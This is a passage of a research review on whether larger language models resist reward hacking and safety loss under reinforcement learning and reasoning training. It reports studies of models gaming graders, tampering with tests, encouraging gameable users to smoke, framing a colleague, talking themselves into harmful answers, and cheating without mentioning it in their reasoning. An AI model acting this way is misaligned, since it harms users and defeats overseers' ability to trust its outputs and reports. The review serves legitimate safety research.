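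With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. With GRPO it stayed between 48% and 53%, and with RLOO it was 67% or 68% at every size. Whether size appears to protect against hacking therefore depends on which algorithm is used. On harmless prompts, RLOO made a larger share of responses worse at 8B (86.1%) than at 2B (79.5%).

The ranking also changed. DAPO's hacking rate was about as high as RLOO's at 2B but the lowest of the three at 8B, so the abstract's description of GRPO as "consistently most resistant" is too strong.

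Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards, and a simple calculation supports this. If one answer in eight gets a reward of +5 and the rest get −1, the +5 answer has an advantage of +6 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. Their explanation for DAPO, which credits its separate clipping limits, is less convincing because the settings they list include only a single clipping range of 0.2.

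The flat rates for GRPO and RLOO fit the argument about honest success, because a larger model gets no extra reward for judging risk better when the reward is the same for every prompt. DAPO's improvement must have some other cause.

The ranking of training methods can also change with model size in ordinary maths training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B on school maths problems. Among five methods that don't use online RL, SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, ranked last at 1.5B, with 38.7% accuracy, but first at 7B, with 85.8%. Li did not run the GRPO-type methods above 1.5B, and part of the reversal came from the format of the answers. The result still shows that a size trend found with one algorithm may not hold for another.

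### Medical answers graded against a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no such protection in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models at 7B, 14B and 32B to answer medical questions, using the same prompts and GRPO settings for each. Every question had a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it met. The models being trained did not see the rubrics.

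Mahmoud and colleagues checked for unearned credit by having three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three graders rejected. That share started near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

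The decline in quality was real, at least at 7B. The 7B model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model size once, stopping at step 475 for 7B, 450 for 14B and 400 for 32B. Unearned credit was rising during training, so the shorter runs probably made the larger models look slightly better, if anything.

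Whether the largest model looks robust can depend heavily on when the experimenter stops training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B on creative writing, with a 4B model choosing the better of two stories. When the 4B judge reasoned before choosing, the 8B writer reached the highest quality, as rated by a separate 32B judge, but its quality began to decline around step 130. The 4B writer peaked around step 320, and the two smallest writers peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460.

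Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this kind of hacking is not confined to small models, and their results support that. The results also favour larger models in one respect. All three sizes received similar rewards from GPT-4o-mini, but the stronger graders gave the larger models higher scores, so the total gap between the two scores must have been smaller for the larger models. The share of unearned credit among their new gains was still much the same as for the smaller models.

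Size also gave little protection in two other experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same learned reward. The larger model improved less, but the gap between the learned reward and a more reliable one was almost the same for both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the gap between the visible and hidden scores persisted after RL in models from 1.5B to 14B. The paper's explanation is that the models were competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

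### Why the image and medical results differ

The two experiments disagree partly because they tested different ranges of sizes. Most of the improvement in Yao and colleagues' experiment came below 8B, and the medical experiment started at 7B. Between 8B and 32B, Yao and colleagues' outcome-only hacking rate fell by less than one point, so neither experiment found a clear benefit from size over the range they share.

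The rewards also failed in different ways. In the image experiment, the outcome-only reward was highest for the correct decision on every clearly labelled prompt, so a model could replace the shortcut of refusing when in doubt with better judgement of risk. The medical experiment had no such alternative, because GPT-4o-mini often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right subject. Mentioning more topics therefore earned both deserved and undeserved credit, and a larger model that became better at covering the rubric would earn both kinds.

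Headroom, the amount of reward left to gain, supports the same conclusion. A model that recognised every risky image prompt would already have the maximum score for its decisions. The medical models were far below their maximum. With the rubric in its prompt, the 7B model scored at least 0.75 out of 1 with the stronger graders, but without the rubric it never scored above about 0.38. Even a much better model could probably still have gained a lot of reward from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

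Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a more accurate grader had a much clearer effect than increasing the model's size. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the 7B model's share of unearned credit stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat that run at 14B or 32B, so whether size helps once the reward is fairly accurate is unknown.

The argument for larger models also assumes that they are no better at finding shortcuts, which is doubtful when the shortcut takes skill. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. Eshuijs and colleagues found more harmful exploitation by larger models in two of their three environments. A small model may have a low hacking rate simply because it can't find the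 exploit.

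## The view that the training environment and earlier safety training decide

On another view, whether a large model is safer than a small one after RL depends on the training environment (the prompts, the simulated users and the reward) and on the models' earlier safety training. The main evidence comes from Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained the same models with the same recipe in three environments and found that the effect of size changed direction between environments.

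### Three chatbots and two kinds of user

Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B. Five are Qwen1.5-Chat models (0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B and 14B), and the other six are Gemma, Llama and Yi models. They trained each model separately in each environment with three seeds, for a total of 99 runs. Each run covered 600 prompts in 300 steps, and the model wrote five answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt.

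They adapted the environments from Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist for users with ongoing problems, such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, it is a general-purpose chatbot, and users ask whether to try something risky for the first time. In Political Question-Answer, users ask for its views on political topics. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicts how the user would rate each answer from 1 to 10, and that prediction is the reward.

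Half of the users are gameable, meaning they give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. The other half want responsible or balanced answers. In one Action Advice example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model hoped to hear that smoking is a good way to stay thin. A Llama model trained in this environment called the idea smart and finished with "Go for it!" A stressed new parent, whose friend had recommended smoking, asked for healthier ways to relax. The same model suggested talking to a healthcare provider.

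A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it encourages the harmful behaviour or, in the political environment, how uncritically it takes the user's side. The harmful-exploitation gap is the score for gameable users minus the score for other users. Eshuijs and colleagues smooth this gap over ten training steps and use its highest value in each run.

### The same recipe, opposite trends

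They compared size and gap with Spearman's rank correlation. It is +1 if the models have the same order by size and by gap, −1 if the two orders are exactly opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Environment | Chatbot's role | Clue to the type of user | Correlation of size and gap before RL | Correlation after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | Stated in the prompt | −0.54 | −0.84 |
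| Action Advice | General helper | Writing style | −0.49 | +0.81 |
| Political Question-Answer | General helper | Writing style | −0.43 | +0.72 |

After RL, larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in Action Advice and Political Question-Answer. Before RL, the correlation between model size and exploitation was negative in all three environments, though not statistically significant in any of them, so the two positive trends arose during training.

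The reversal rules out some simple explanations. For example, if the learning rate had merely been too low for the large models, they should have changed less in every environment, but they developed the larger gaps in two of the three.

The trends for Therapy Talk and Action Advice don't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations between −0.94 and −0.82 for Therapy Talk and between 0.60 and 0.82 for Action Advice. For the political environment, the same check gave correlations between 0.12 and 0.56, all below the 0.72 reported for the full set of models. Leaving out single models normally moves a correlation both up and down, so one of these political results probably contains an error or comes from different data. The correlation is positive in both, but its strength is uncertain.

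These correlations also mix size with differences between developers. The two largest models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 14B and Meta's Llama 2 13B, had different safety training. Among the Qwen1.5 models alone, the larger ones did have smaller gaps in Therapy Talk, apart from an unusual result at 4B.

Another difficulty is that the gap measures targeting. A model that encourages everyone to smoke has a gap of zero, while one that encourages only the gameable half of users has a large gap, even though it gives bad advice to fewer people. In Action Advice and Political Question-Answer, a model has to recognise gameable users from how they write, which small models may be unable to do. The positive correlations therefore show that larger models are better at selective exploitation, but they don't establish that larger models give more harmful advice in total.

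The link between harm and reward also varied across environments. Among answers to gameable users, the harm score alone explained 65% of the variation in reward in the political environment, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. In Therapy Talk, asking the user questions raised the reward, so a model could please a gameable user without encouraging them to have another drink. This resembles the image experiment by Yao and colleagues, where better judgement of risk also earned more reward. However, the models gave fewer harmful answers in Therapy Talk to begin with, which by itself would make harm explain less of the variation in reward.

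### Turning Action Advice into Therapy Talk

Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three cumulative steps to find out which features caused the reversal.

They first made the chatbot a therapist, in both the model's instructions and the simulated user's. This change alone removed the positive correlation between model size and the gap, probably because the role amounts to an instruction to be cautious, and larger models follow such instructions better.

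Next they stated the user's vulnerability in the prompt, as Therapy Talk does. One patient in Therapy Talk, for example, acts on advice from authority figures without question, according to her notes. The correlation moved slightly towards the negative one found in Therapy Talk, but it varied too much for the change to be reliable.

Finally, they drew the messages of both kinds of user from the same pool, so that writing style no longer distinguished the two groups. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after this change. The users were still asking about first-time risks rather than long-standing problems, so the severity of the problem is not needed to explain the reversal.

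Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that large models respond better to explicit warnings, but also make better use of subtle signs that a user wants approval. They say that the therapist role and equal writing style are both necessary for the protective effect of size. Their results support this for writing style, because the other two changes were not enough without it. But every modified version included the therapist role, so the results don't show that it is necessary.

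A full factorial design would test every combination of the three changes, giving eight versions. In two of them, the model would have no information about the type of user, so only six could be informative. Eshuijs and colleagues ran four. The most useful missing version would state the user's vulnerability and keep writing style equal, but use the general-purpose chatbot instead of the therapist. If larger models were safer in that version too, the therapist role would not be necessary for the result.

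The therapist step also changed the simulated user's instructions, which may have changed the reward. A therapist's refusal to engage may get a different rating than a general chatbot's. Some of the effect could therefore come from the reward rather than from how the model interprets its role.

### Models without safety training

To test whether size itself protected models in Therapy Talk, Eshuijs and colleagues trained the 7B base versions of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 with the same GRPO settings as the chat models. Both developed large gaps, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while the 7B chat models showed little or no harmful exploitation. The researchers therefore credit safety training for protecting the larger chat models.

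This is good evidence that 7 billion parameters are not enough for protection, but weaker evidence that safety training in particular provides it, because a chat model has also learned to hold a conversation and follow instructions. A base model may ignore the instruction to act as a therapist. A cleaner comparison would use two chat models with the same instruction tuning, only one of which had also learned to refuse harmful requests.

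The test also does not explain why protection increased with size among the chat models. The 0.5B chat model had gone through its developer's post-training too, yet it became one of the more exploitative models in Therapy Talk. Larger models may retain more from the same safety training, or developers may train them more carefully. Testing base models at only one size cannot separate these possibilities. Measuring the interaction between size and safety training would require base and chat versions at several sizes.

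Earlier training can also make a model less safe. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models number puzzles in which they could either solve the problem or tamper with the test. When as little as 1% of the examples in earlier fine-tuning showed cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the behaviour returned during RL. If the sizes in a model family had slightly different fine-tuning data, they could easily differ in reward hacking for reasons unrelated to size.

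### Learning only from what the model already writes

GRPO is on-policy, so the model learns only from answers it has just written. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this preserves the effect of safety training through what they call a safety buffer. If safety training has made harmful answers very unlikely, the model hardly ever writes one for RL to reinforce.

The idea is numerically plausible. In each run, a model wrote 1,500 answers to gameable users. If its initial rate of seriously harmful answers was one in 100, about 15 would appear even if its behaviour didn't change. If the rate was one in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one would be only 14%.

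But the buffer is weaker than this suggests, because harm comes in degrees. A model can move from "see a doctor" to "go for it" in small steps. If one answer in a group of five is slightly more encouraging and is rated one point higher than the other four, GRPO's formula gives it an advantage of +2. It would get the same advantage if it were rated eight points higher. Repeated updates like this can gradually make the typical answer more encouraging, until seriously harmful answers are no longer rare.

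The results in Therapy Talk fit this gradual account better than the simple one. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen models all started with a gap of zero, but their gaps differed widely by the end. If harmful answers at the start decided the outcome, the three models should have ended with similar gaps. The models could still have given rare harmful answers at the start, though. Eshuijs and colleagues checked the starting behaviour with 100 answers from each model, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers.

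Eshuijs and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, which measured how improbable harmful answers were compared with safe ones under each model's original weights. Across all 11 models, this relative improbability was unrelated to size. Within a family, harmful answers were usually less probable in the more capable models, including in the two environments where larger models later developed bigger gaps. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the mechanism, under which models that start out safer should be better protected in every environment. The researchers conclude that the difference lies in how robust the safety training is, but their only measure of robustness is the result of the RL itself.

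#### Evidence from other training methods

The experiments behind the three environments are less reassuring. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave almost entirely harmless answers except in some cases of Action Advice. They trained it with repeated rounds of KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy environment were gameable, the model learned to target them. Gemma 2 models of up to 27B also became much more harmful.

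Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the two methods select answers. In each round of KTO, the program picks the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful answer with a high rating is likely to enter the training data. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt. This is probably part of the explanation, but GRPO also reinforces a rare answer that beats the other four in its group. The KTO training was also on-policy, because its conversations came from the latest version of the model, so on-policy training is evidently not enough to keep a safety-trained model safe.

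The claim that other methods bypass the buffer also lacks a direct test. Eshuijs and colleagues report no off-policy runs, in which a model would learn from answers written by another model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) does compare RL with imitation in four games that contain loopholes. In several cases, exploits learned through RL persisted more than those learned by imitating another model. So even if on-policy training makes bad behavior harder to acquire, it may also make that behavior harder to remove.

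#### Evidence from programming tasks

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran a larger test of how rare behaviour spreads, using rewards from running code. They trained 0.6B and 4B Qwen3 models with GRPO on programming problems, in 325 runs. In one environment, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that passed any solution. They recorded the step at which at least half of the answers involved cheating.

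A model that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and one that hardly cheated could discover the trick and adopt it quickly. Generating more answers per prompt tended to speed this up. If a model cheats once in a thousand answers, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including at least one that cheats, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Any buffer therefore depends on the group size, and the chatbot experiment used five answers per prompt, which is few for reasoning RL.

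The order of the problems also affected when cheating became widespread. Using the same pool of problems, Deng and colleagues found orderings that delayed it by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Training on easy problems first led to earlier cheating, possibly because once only hard problems are left, the model produces few correct answers that could be reinforced instead of cheats.

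They chose these orderings with a simulator that tracks how the probabilities of correct and cheating answers change for each problem. After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, they used it to forecast when the 4B model would start cheating, based only on the answers that model gave before training. The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five real runs. This suggests that the two sizes responded to training in much the same way in this environment, and differed mainly in their behaviour before training. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it supports the view that size matters less than starting behaviour and the details of the environment.

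#### When the safe behaviour is missing

The same mechanism can also work against safety, because RL cannot reinforce good behaviour that a model never tries. This happened in the grid games of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models moved back and forth over one rewarded square and never completed a lap. Both collected about 22 points of visible reward but ended near zero on the hidden score, where completing laps would have earned about 50. In Absent Supervisor, where a similar failure occurred, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut, but the model still settled on it.

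The outcome depended more on the game than on the size of the model. Training worked well across the sizes in Distributional Shift, which tests whether a model copes with a changed layout. In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water because ending the game quickly lost fewer points than wandering about. One 14B run reached the goal, but other runs at that size did not reach it reliably. Absent Supervisor offers a shortcut that is punished only when a supervisor is present. The better 7B runs scored about 25 on the visible measure and 10 on the hidden one, and the 14B model scored about 40 and 25. The larger model scored higher on both measures, but the gap between the visible and hidden scores was about 15 points at both sizes.

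### How far the chatbot results apply to reasoning models

The rewards in the chatbot experiment came from simulated user satisfaction, not checked answers. A maths checker does not reward flattery, so a model trained with one has no gameable user to exploit. The results are therefore more relevant to developers who combine reasoning RL with training on user ratings, and provide little evidence about whether maths training alone would make a model more willing to encourage smoking. Answers were also capped at 256 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning.

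The simulated users' satisfaction ratings are uncertain. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the same answers, its predictions of user satisfaction came within one point of the original ratings only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for its harm scores. Three human annotators also ranked the answers by harm in much the same order as the judge. The harm scores are therefore fairly reliable, but training with a different simulated user might have led the models to behave differently.

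Training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapter rank was the same at every size, so the added weights made up a smaller share of wider models. This could have limited how much the larger models changed, but it cannot explain why they developed bigger gaps in two environments. Training all the weights might weaken safe behaviour that persisted through 300 steps with adapters. A drift penalty in GRPO would also help preserve earlier behaviour, but the published table of settings gives no value for it.

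None of the 11 models in the experiment was larger than 14B, and most are from generations that predate current reasoning models. A trend from 0.5B to 14B could level off or reverse in larger models.

### A reversal at 70B without RL

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports such a reversal with consistency training, which teaches a model to give consistent answers, for example by fine-tuning it on its own most confident ones. This method involves no reinforcement learning, so the result shows that a safety effect can change direction with size, but not that this happens with reasoning RL.

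Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, such as reward hacking, and then applied consistency training. In models from 7B to 20B, reward hacking fell in 58% of runs. At 70B it fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23 percentage points on average. They suggest that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, and that consistency training therefore strengthens the hacks.

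The ten runs at 70B applied five methods of consistency training to two versions of one Llama model, with one seed, so they were not independent. If they had been, and each had a 58% chance of reducing reward hacking, all ten would fail to reduce it about once in 6,000 attempts. The 70B models also trained with a lower learning rate and at least twice as many passes through the data, so these settings, rather than size, may explain the reversal.

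The direction of the effect also depended on the behaviour. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice makes a model harmful more generally, fell in all ten runs at 70B. When Africa and Mani compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same 8B Llama model, earlier tuning made a large difference to sycophancy but almost none to reward hacking. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points in the base version and left it almost unchanged in the tuned one, but it reduced reward hacking by about 15 points in both.

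## The view that reasoning training weakens safety at every size

Some researchers think reasoning training weakens refusals in models of every size, even when all the training problems are harmless. A model trained only on maths or code learns to attempt whatever it is given, and it may attempt requests it used to refuse. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that reasoning RL can make models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) and more likely to leak private information in their long reasoning.

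Models lose the most safety when they are trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. The evidence on RL is more limited, and the losses are much smaller.

### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) compared nine open reasoning models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from. All nine had been trained on harmless material such as maths, science and code. Yong and Bach tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. The ordinary models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as harmful even if it was mostly unhelpful and contained a single useful detail, so stricter scoring would probably give lower rates.

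Yong and Bach found that a model's reasoning sometimes identifies a request as harmful and then includes a justification for answering it anyway, such as an assumption that the user has a legitimate purpose. They call this self-jailbreaking. It preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains only part of the problem. The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to label the same requests, the models marked 95% to 99% as unsafe.

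To test whether the excuses have an effect, Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured two patterns in its internal activity, one associated with complying and one with perceiving harm. In 102 hand-checked examples, they regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences strengthened the compliance pattern by 3.1 units and weakened the harm pattern by 2.9, while the replacements changed neither by more than 0.2. However, at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance pattern was already much stronger than in the original Qwen model. The training had therefore changed how the model reacts to a harmful request, as well as letting it make excuses.

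Three of the nine models can be compared by size. The s1.1 models at 7B, 14B and 32B all started from Qwen2.5-Instruct and learned to imitate about 1,000 worked examples. The rate of harmful answers was at least 60% at each size, so larger size gave little protection against the effects of this imitation training.

Yong and Bach remedied the loss of safety by retraining s1.1-7B with only 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into the original 1,000. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in maths and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, it still made an excuse in its reasoning before refusing.

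### The cost of restoring refusals

Restoring safety after reasoning training caused a larger loss of accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. They counted its harmful answers to 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, and measured its average accuracy on three maths and science tests.

| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
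|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after training on short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after training on reasoned safety examples | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before any reasoning training. The short examples all used the same brief reasoning, so they may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. The longer examples preserved most of the accuracy but only halved the harmful answers. In LIMO, another 32B model trained by imitation, harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5% with the longer examples.

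Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax and suggest that it is unavoidable when safety training comes last. Yong and Bach's result suggests that developers can avoid most of it by mixing in the safety examples earlier, although Yong and Bach used a smaller model and different examples. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the model that gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time may also refuse many harmless requests.

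### Sorting imitation from RL

All the reasoning models in *Safety Tax* learned by imitation, as did five of Yong and Bach's nine, including the three s1.1 models. A sixth learned by both imitation and RL, and the 0.6B model's training method is unknown. Yong and Bach list the other two as RL models, but one of these, a 1.5B model from Nvidia, started from a distilled version of R1.

That leaves one model, the 14B UniReason, and Yong and Bach say only that it started from Qwen3. This could mean the finished Qwen3-14B, which had already learned by imitation, or the base version, which had little refusal behaviour to lose. Either way, one RL model at one size is poor evidence for a claim about every size.

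*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its most striking result, a fall in safety score from 80% to 20%, comes from distilled models. Its RL models did give more stereotyped answers than the matching instruct models (14.4% against 4.9%) and scored higher on toxicity (31% against 18%), but at least one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, also began as a distilled R1 model. The distilled models averaged only 20% on toxicity, so RL itself may still have added some harm.

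Comparing different methods is fairer when they start from the same model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 BeaverTails requests, using a different automatic judge from the one in *Safety Tax*. The table shows the share of harmful answers in both studies.

| Reasoning training | Method | Huang and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
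|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Maths problems | RL | – | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker | Imitation | – | 27.5% |
| LIMO | Imitation | 29.5% | – |
| s1.1 | Imitation | 60.4% | 50.3% |

The two studies found similar rises in the rate for s1.1, of 44 and 40 points, but RL on maths problems raised it by 6 points. The on-policy safety buffer proposed by Eshuijs and colleagues could explain some of the contrast. Another likely reason is that the RL changed the model less in every respect. Cho and colleagues say that it maintained or modestly improved reasoning, whereas s1.1 gained 23 points of accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests. If the two methods produced equal gains in accuracy, their effects on the rate might be more similar.

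Smaller models show the same contrast. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruct models from 1.7B to 8B on maths and on code, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once with supervised fine-tuning. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal and sycophancy. Scores moved by 1.5 points on average under RL and by 5.0 under supervised fine-tuning. Only 3 of the 60 RL results counted as clear shifts. All three came from Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, and one was an improvement in resisting jailbreaks. The four models differ in family or generation as well as size, so they are not a controlled size series.

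Elcock and colleagues also added a drift penalty to the fine-tuning of two models. With the strongest penalty, the average shift fell from 4.7 points to 2.3. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from the drift penalty often used with it.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, could examine individual training stages because the developers of OLMo 3 released their 7B model after each one. They built an instruct version and a thinking version from the same base model. The thinking version was already less safe than the instruct version before its RL began. After the imitation stage, its rate of unsafe answers was 5.9 points higher on the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 9.0 points higher on the AILuminate benchmark. By the end of RL, the gaps had narrowed to 3.7 and 5.6 points, largely because the instruct version had become less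 safe. The two versions also trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Thinking can make answers less safe even when the weights stay the same. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, and Latif and colleagues compared both settings at four sizes.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
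| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate rose at every size, as the view predicts, but the increases were small compared with the differences between sizes. Cho and colleagues asked every model to think step by step, so longer thinking is less likely to have distorted their before-and-after comparisons.

### Maths RL at 7B and 32B

Cho and colleagues tested this view most directly, using GRPO to train the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on maths problems. The table gives the share of harmful answers to five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. The last row, calculated from the others, combines all the prompts.

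| Prompts | Number | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 14.3% | 17.1% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Hate speech | 178 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 27.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Harmful questions | 100 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| All | 1,418 | 14.5% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 13.8% |

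Cho and colleagues conclude that reasoning RL preserves safety, because harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points across all their comparisons. But the results differed between starting models. Two of the comparisons start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails requests before RL and to 53% or 38% afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Harmful answers on BeaverTails rose in all three comparisons that start from an instruct model, though only from 14.3% to 14.9% for a 7B model trained on code.

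For the 32B model, the BeaverTails increase is nearly four standard errors from zero, assuming the responses are independent. The increase at 7B is 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. Over all the prompts, the rate rose by 2.3 points at 7B and 4.0 points at 32B. These increases differ by less than one standard error, so we can't tell which size is more affected. There is no sign that the larger model was better protected, although it gave fewer harmful answers than the smaller one after training.

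The recipe may also have differed between sizes. The published settings appear to give a drift penalty of 0.0001 for the 7B model and 0.001 for the 32B. The stronger penalty should have kept the 32B model closer to its original behaviour, which makes its larger increase more surprising.

#### The theoretical argument

Cho and colleagues also argue from theory that maths RL should leave safety alone. They treat each answer as the result of one of many possible lines of reasoning. Write s for the probability that a line leads to a safe answer and g for the probability that it leads to a correct one. If training reaches the optimum of the RL objective with drift penalty β, then

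change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

The covariance and the average are taken over the lines of reasoning the original model would produce. If safety and correctness are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The formula's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the effect in dispute, the spillover from maths training to harmful requests. A maths reward is equal for every answer to a harmful request, so under the formula the optimal model would respond exactly as before. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a maths problem can change its response to a harmful request.

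For cases where safety and correctness are related, Cho and colleagues prove an upper bound on the change. With a β this small, the bound is too loose to be reassuring. It permits a change of 100 percentage points if half of the original lines of reasoning always lead to a correct answer and the other half never do.

### When the model can cheat

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might also become less trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened to a model it trained on its own production coding environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with two families of open models, Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B and 120B).

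The researchers used RL to train the models on programming problems with three planted loopholes. In some runs, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they gave no hints but first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. Control runs used the same RL with the loopholes closed.

With hints, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues ran six tests of wider misconduct and averaged the results. The figures below are for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two seeds per size.

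| Size | Average misconduct | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| 32B | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. A rate of 65% on that test adds 10.8 points to the average over six tests. The control run at 7B had also drifted towards misconduct, so the contribution of the cheating is less clear at that size. At 32B, the increase over the control was statistically significant.

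The smaller Olmo model behaved worse in these runs, but not in the runs with hints, where the worst 32B run averaged 6.4% and the worst 7B run 4.3%. The average for GPT-OSS-120B fell when the researchers combined hints and documents. Whether cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up, with no consistent effect of size.

It is unclear why Anthropic found a stronger effect, since outsiders can't access its model's weights and don't know the details of its training. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic found no extra misconduct from training on the documents alone, whereas in the replication this training increased misconduct in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model in each family, before any RL. They also revised the tests so that gibberish and misunderstandings no longer counted as misconduct, which would tend to lower the scores.

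The drift penalty may also matter. Models trained with a high penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suspect that this unspoken cheating spreads less. If they are right, a penalty that protects earlier behaviour could also make cheating harder to detect.

### When the reward includes safety

Critics of this view reply that safety depends more on what RL rewards than on whether a model undergoes RL. OLMo 3's developers trained the same 7B base model with several kinds of RL. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Latif and colleagues found 55.7% after RL on general tasks, 35.1% after maths, 25.7% after code and 10.3% after instruction following. The training data differed too, but these models are all the same size and their rates span 45 points. Maths RL lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench but raised it on AILuminate,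 from 35.4% to 39.2%, so the direction of its effect depends on the test.
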